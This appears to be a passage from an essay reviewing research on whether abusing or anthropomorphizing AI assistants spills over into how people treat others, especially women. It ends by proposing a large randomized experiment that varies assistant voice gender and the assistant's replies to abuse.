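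Good behaviour by an agent may not spread as easily. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2019 experiment by Velez and colleagues in which 184 people played a video game with a helpful partner and could then give credits to a stranger. Participants gave more if they thought their partner was human, but a helpful computer seemed to make them less generous.

Making agents seem more emotional could lead people to treat each other worse. *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) reports on experiments by Kim and McGill in which people who encountered emotionally capable agents saw the machines as more human and other people as less human. They also became more tolerant of mistreating people. A company that made its assistant seem hurt by insults in order to discourage them might therefore protect the assistant but harm people.

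Almost all these experiments measured effects within a single session. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed people who used a companion chatbot every day for 21 days. Those who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were more likely to say it had affected their relationships with family and friends. This fits Guingrich and Graziano's argument that carry-over depends on people attributing a mind to the agent. But people who wanted more social contact were also more likely to see the chatbot as humanlike, and the participants were reporting on their own relationships.

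None of these experiments measured whether abusing a female agent changes how people treat women, and the review by Gu and colleagues describes none that did. In the cartoon experiment by Song-Nichols and Young, children gave more stereotyped answers after watching female robots in stereotypical jobs, but the children did not interact with the robots.

### An experiment that would settle it

*Spillover of Empathy* (Che, Fan and Meng, 2026) is a registered trial in which participants chat with an AI for ten minutes and then get the chance to help real strangers. The topic and the chatbot's empathy vary at random. Measuring what people do for a stranger is better than asking them whether they have become less kind.

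Spillover from abuse is harder to test. If researchers tell people to insult an agent, the insults are partly an act, but if they wait for people to do it unprompted, those who do will be the most aggressive users. Researchers can avoid both problems by varying how the agent replies, which can change how much people abuse it. In Li and colleagues' test on Alexa, users reoffended about half as often when the chatbot changed the subject as when it only refused, whether or not it also rebuked them.

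Suppose a company randomly gives each new user's assistant a male or female voice, using several voices of each gender. When a user first insults or harasses the assistant, the software randomly picks one of three replies and uses it for the next month.

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal, or refusal with a change of subject | Habit, because the first group should commit more abuse and neither group hears an objection |
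| Refusal or rebuke, both with a change of subject | The lesson that abuse has no cost, because both groups should commit similar amounts of abuse but only one hears an objection |
| Female or male voice, among all users | Confirmation of the stereotype, including among polite users |

The last comparison has to include everyone, because the voice itself may affect who becomes abusive.

At the end of the month, a university would invite the same users to an apparently unrelated paid task, and explain the connection afterwards. Each participant would work by text with a woman and a man who both make the same small mistake. The participant would then write feedback to each and divide a bonus between them. Raters who don't know which assistant the participant had would score the feedback for hostility. The main outcome would be how much worse the participant treats the woman than the man. Participants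 would fill in a questionnaire on hostile sexism last, so that it doesn't give away the study's purpose.

If extra abuse of a female-voiced assistant makes people treat the woman worse but not the man, and extra abuse of a male-voiced one has no such effect, Vijeyarasa is right. If people become equally harsh to both, abuse makes people harsher in general, not especially toward women. If they become kinder to both, those who defend abuse as a way of letting off steam have a point. The researchers should repeat the task with new partners three months after the assistants return to their normal replies, to see whether any change lasts.

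The experiment would need about 3,300 abusive users, or about 545 for each of the six combinations of voice and reply. That would give it an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as big as the one Tey and colleagues found, if the effect appeared only with a female voice. If one user in 20 were abusive, the company would have to enrol about 65,000 users, and more if many turned down the second task. Most universities could not run an experiment this large, but the makers of the main assistants could, and Li and colleagues have already compared replies across nearly 10,000 conversations with offensive users. Adults who share a home with the participants could also do the second task, which would show whether overhearing the abuse affects them.
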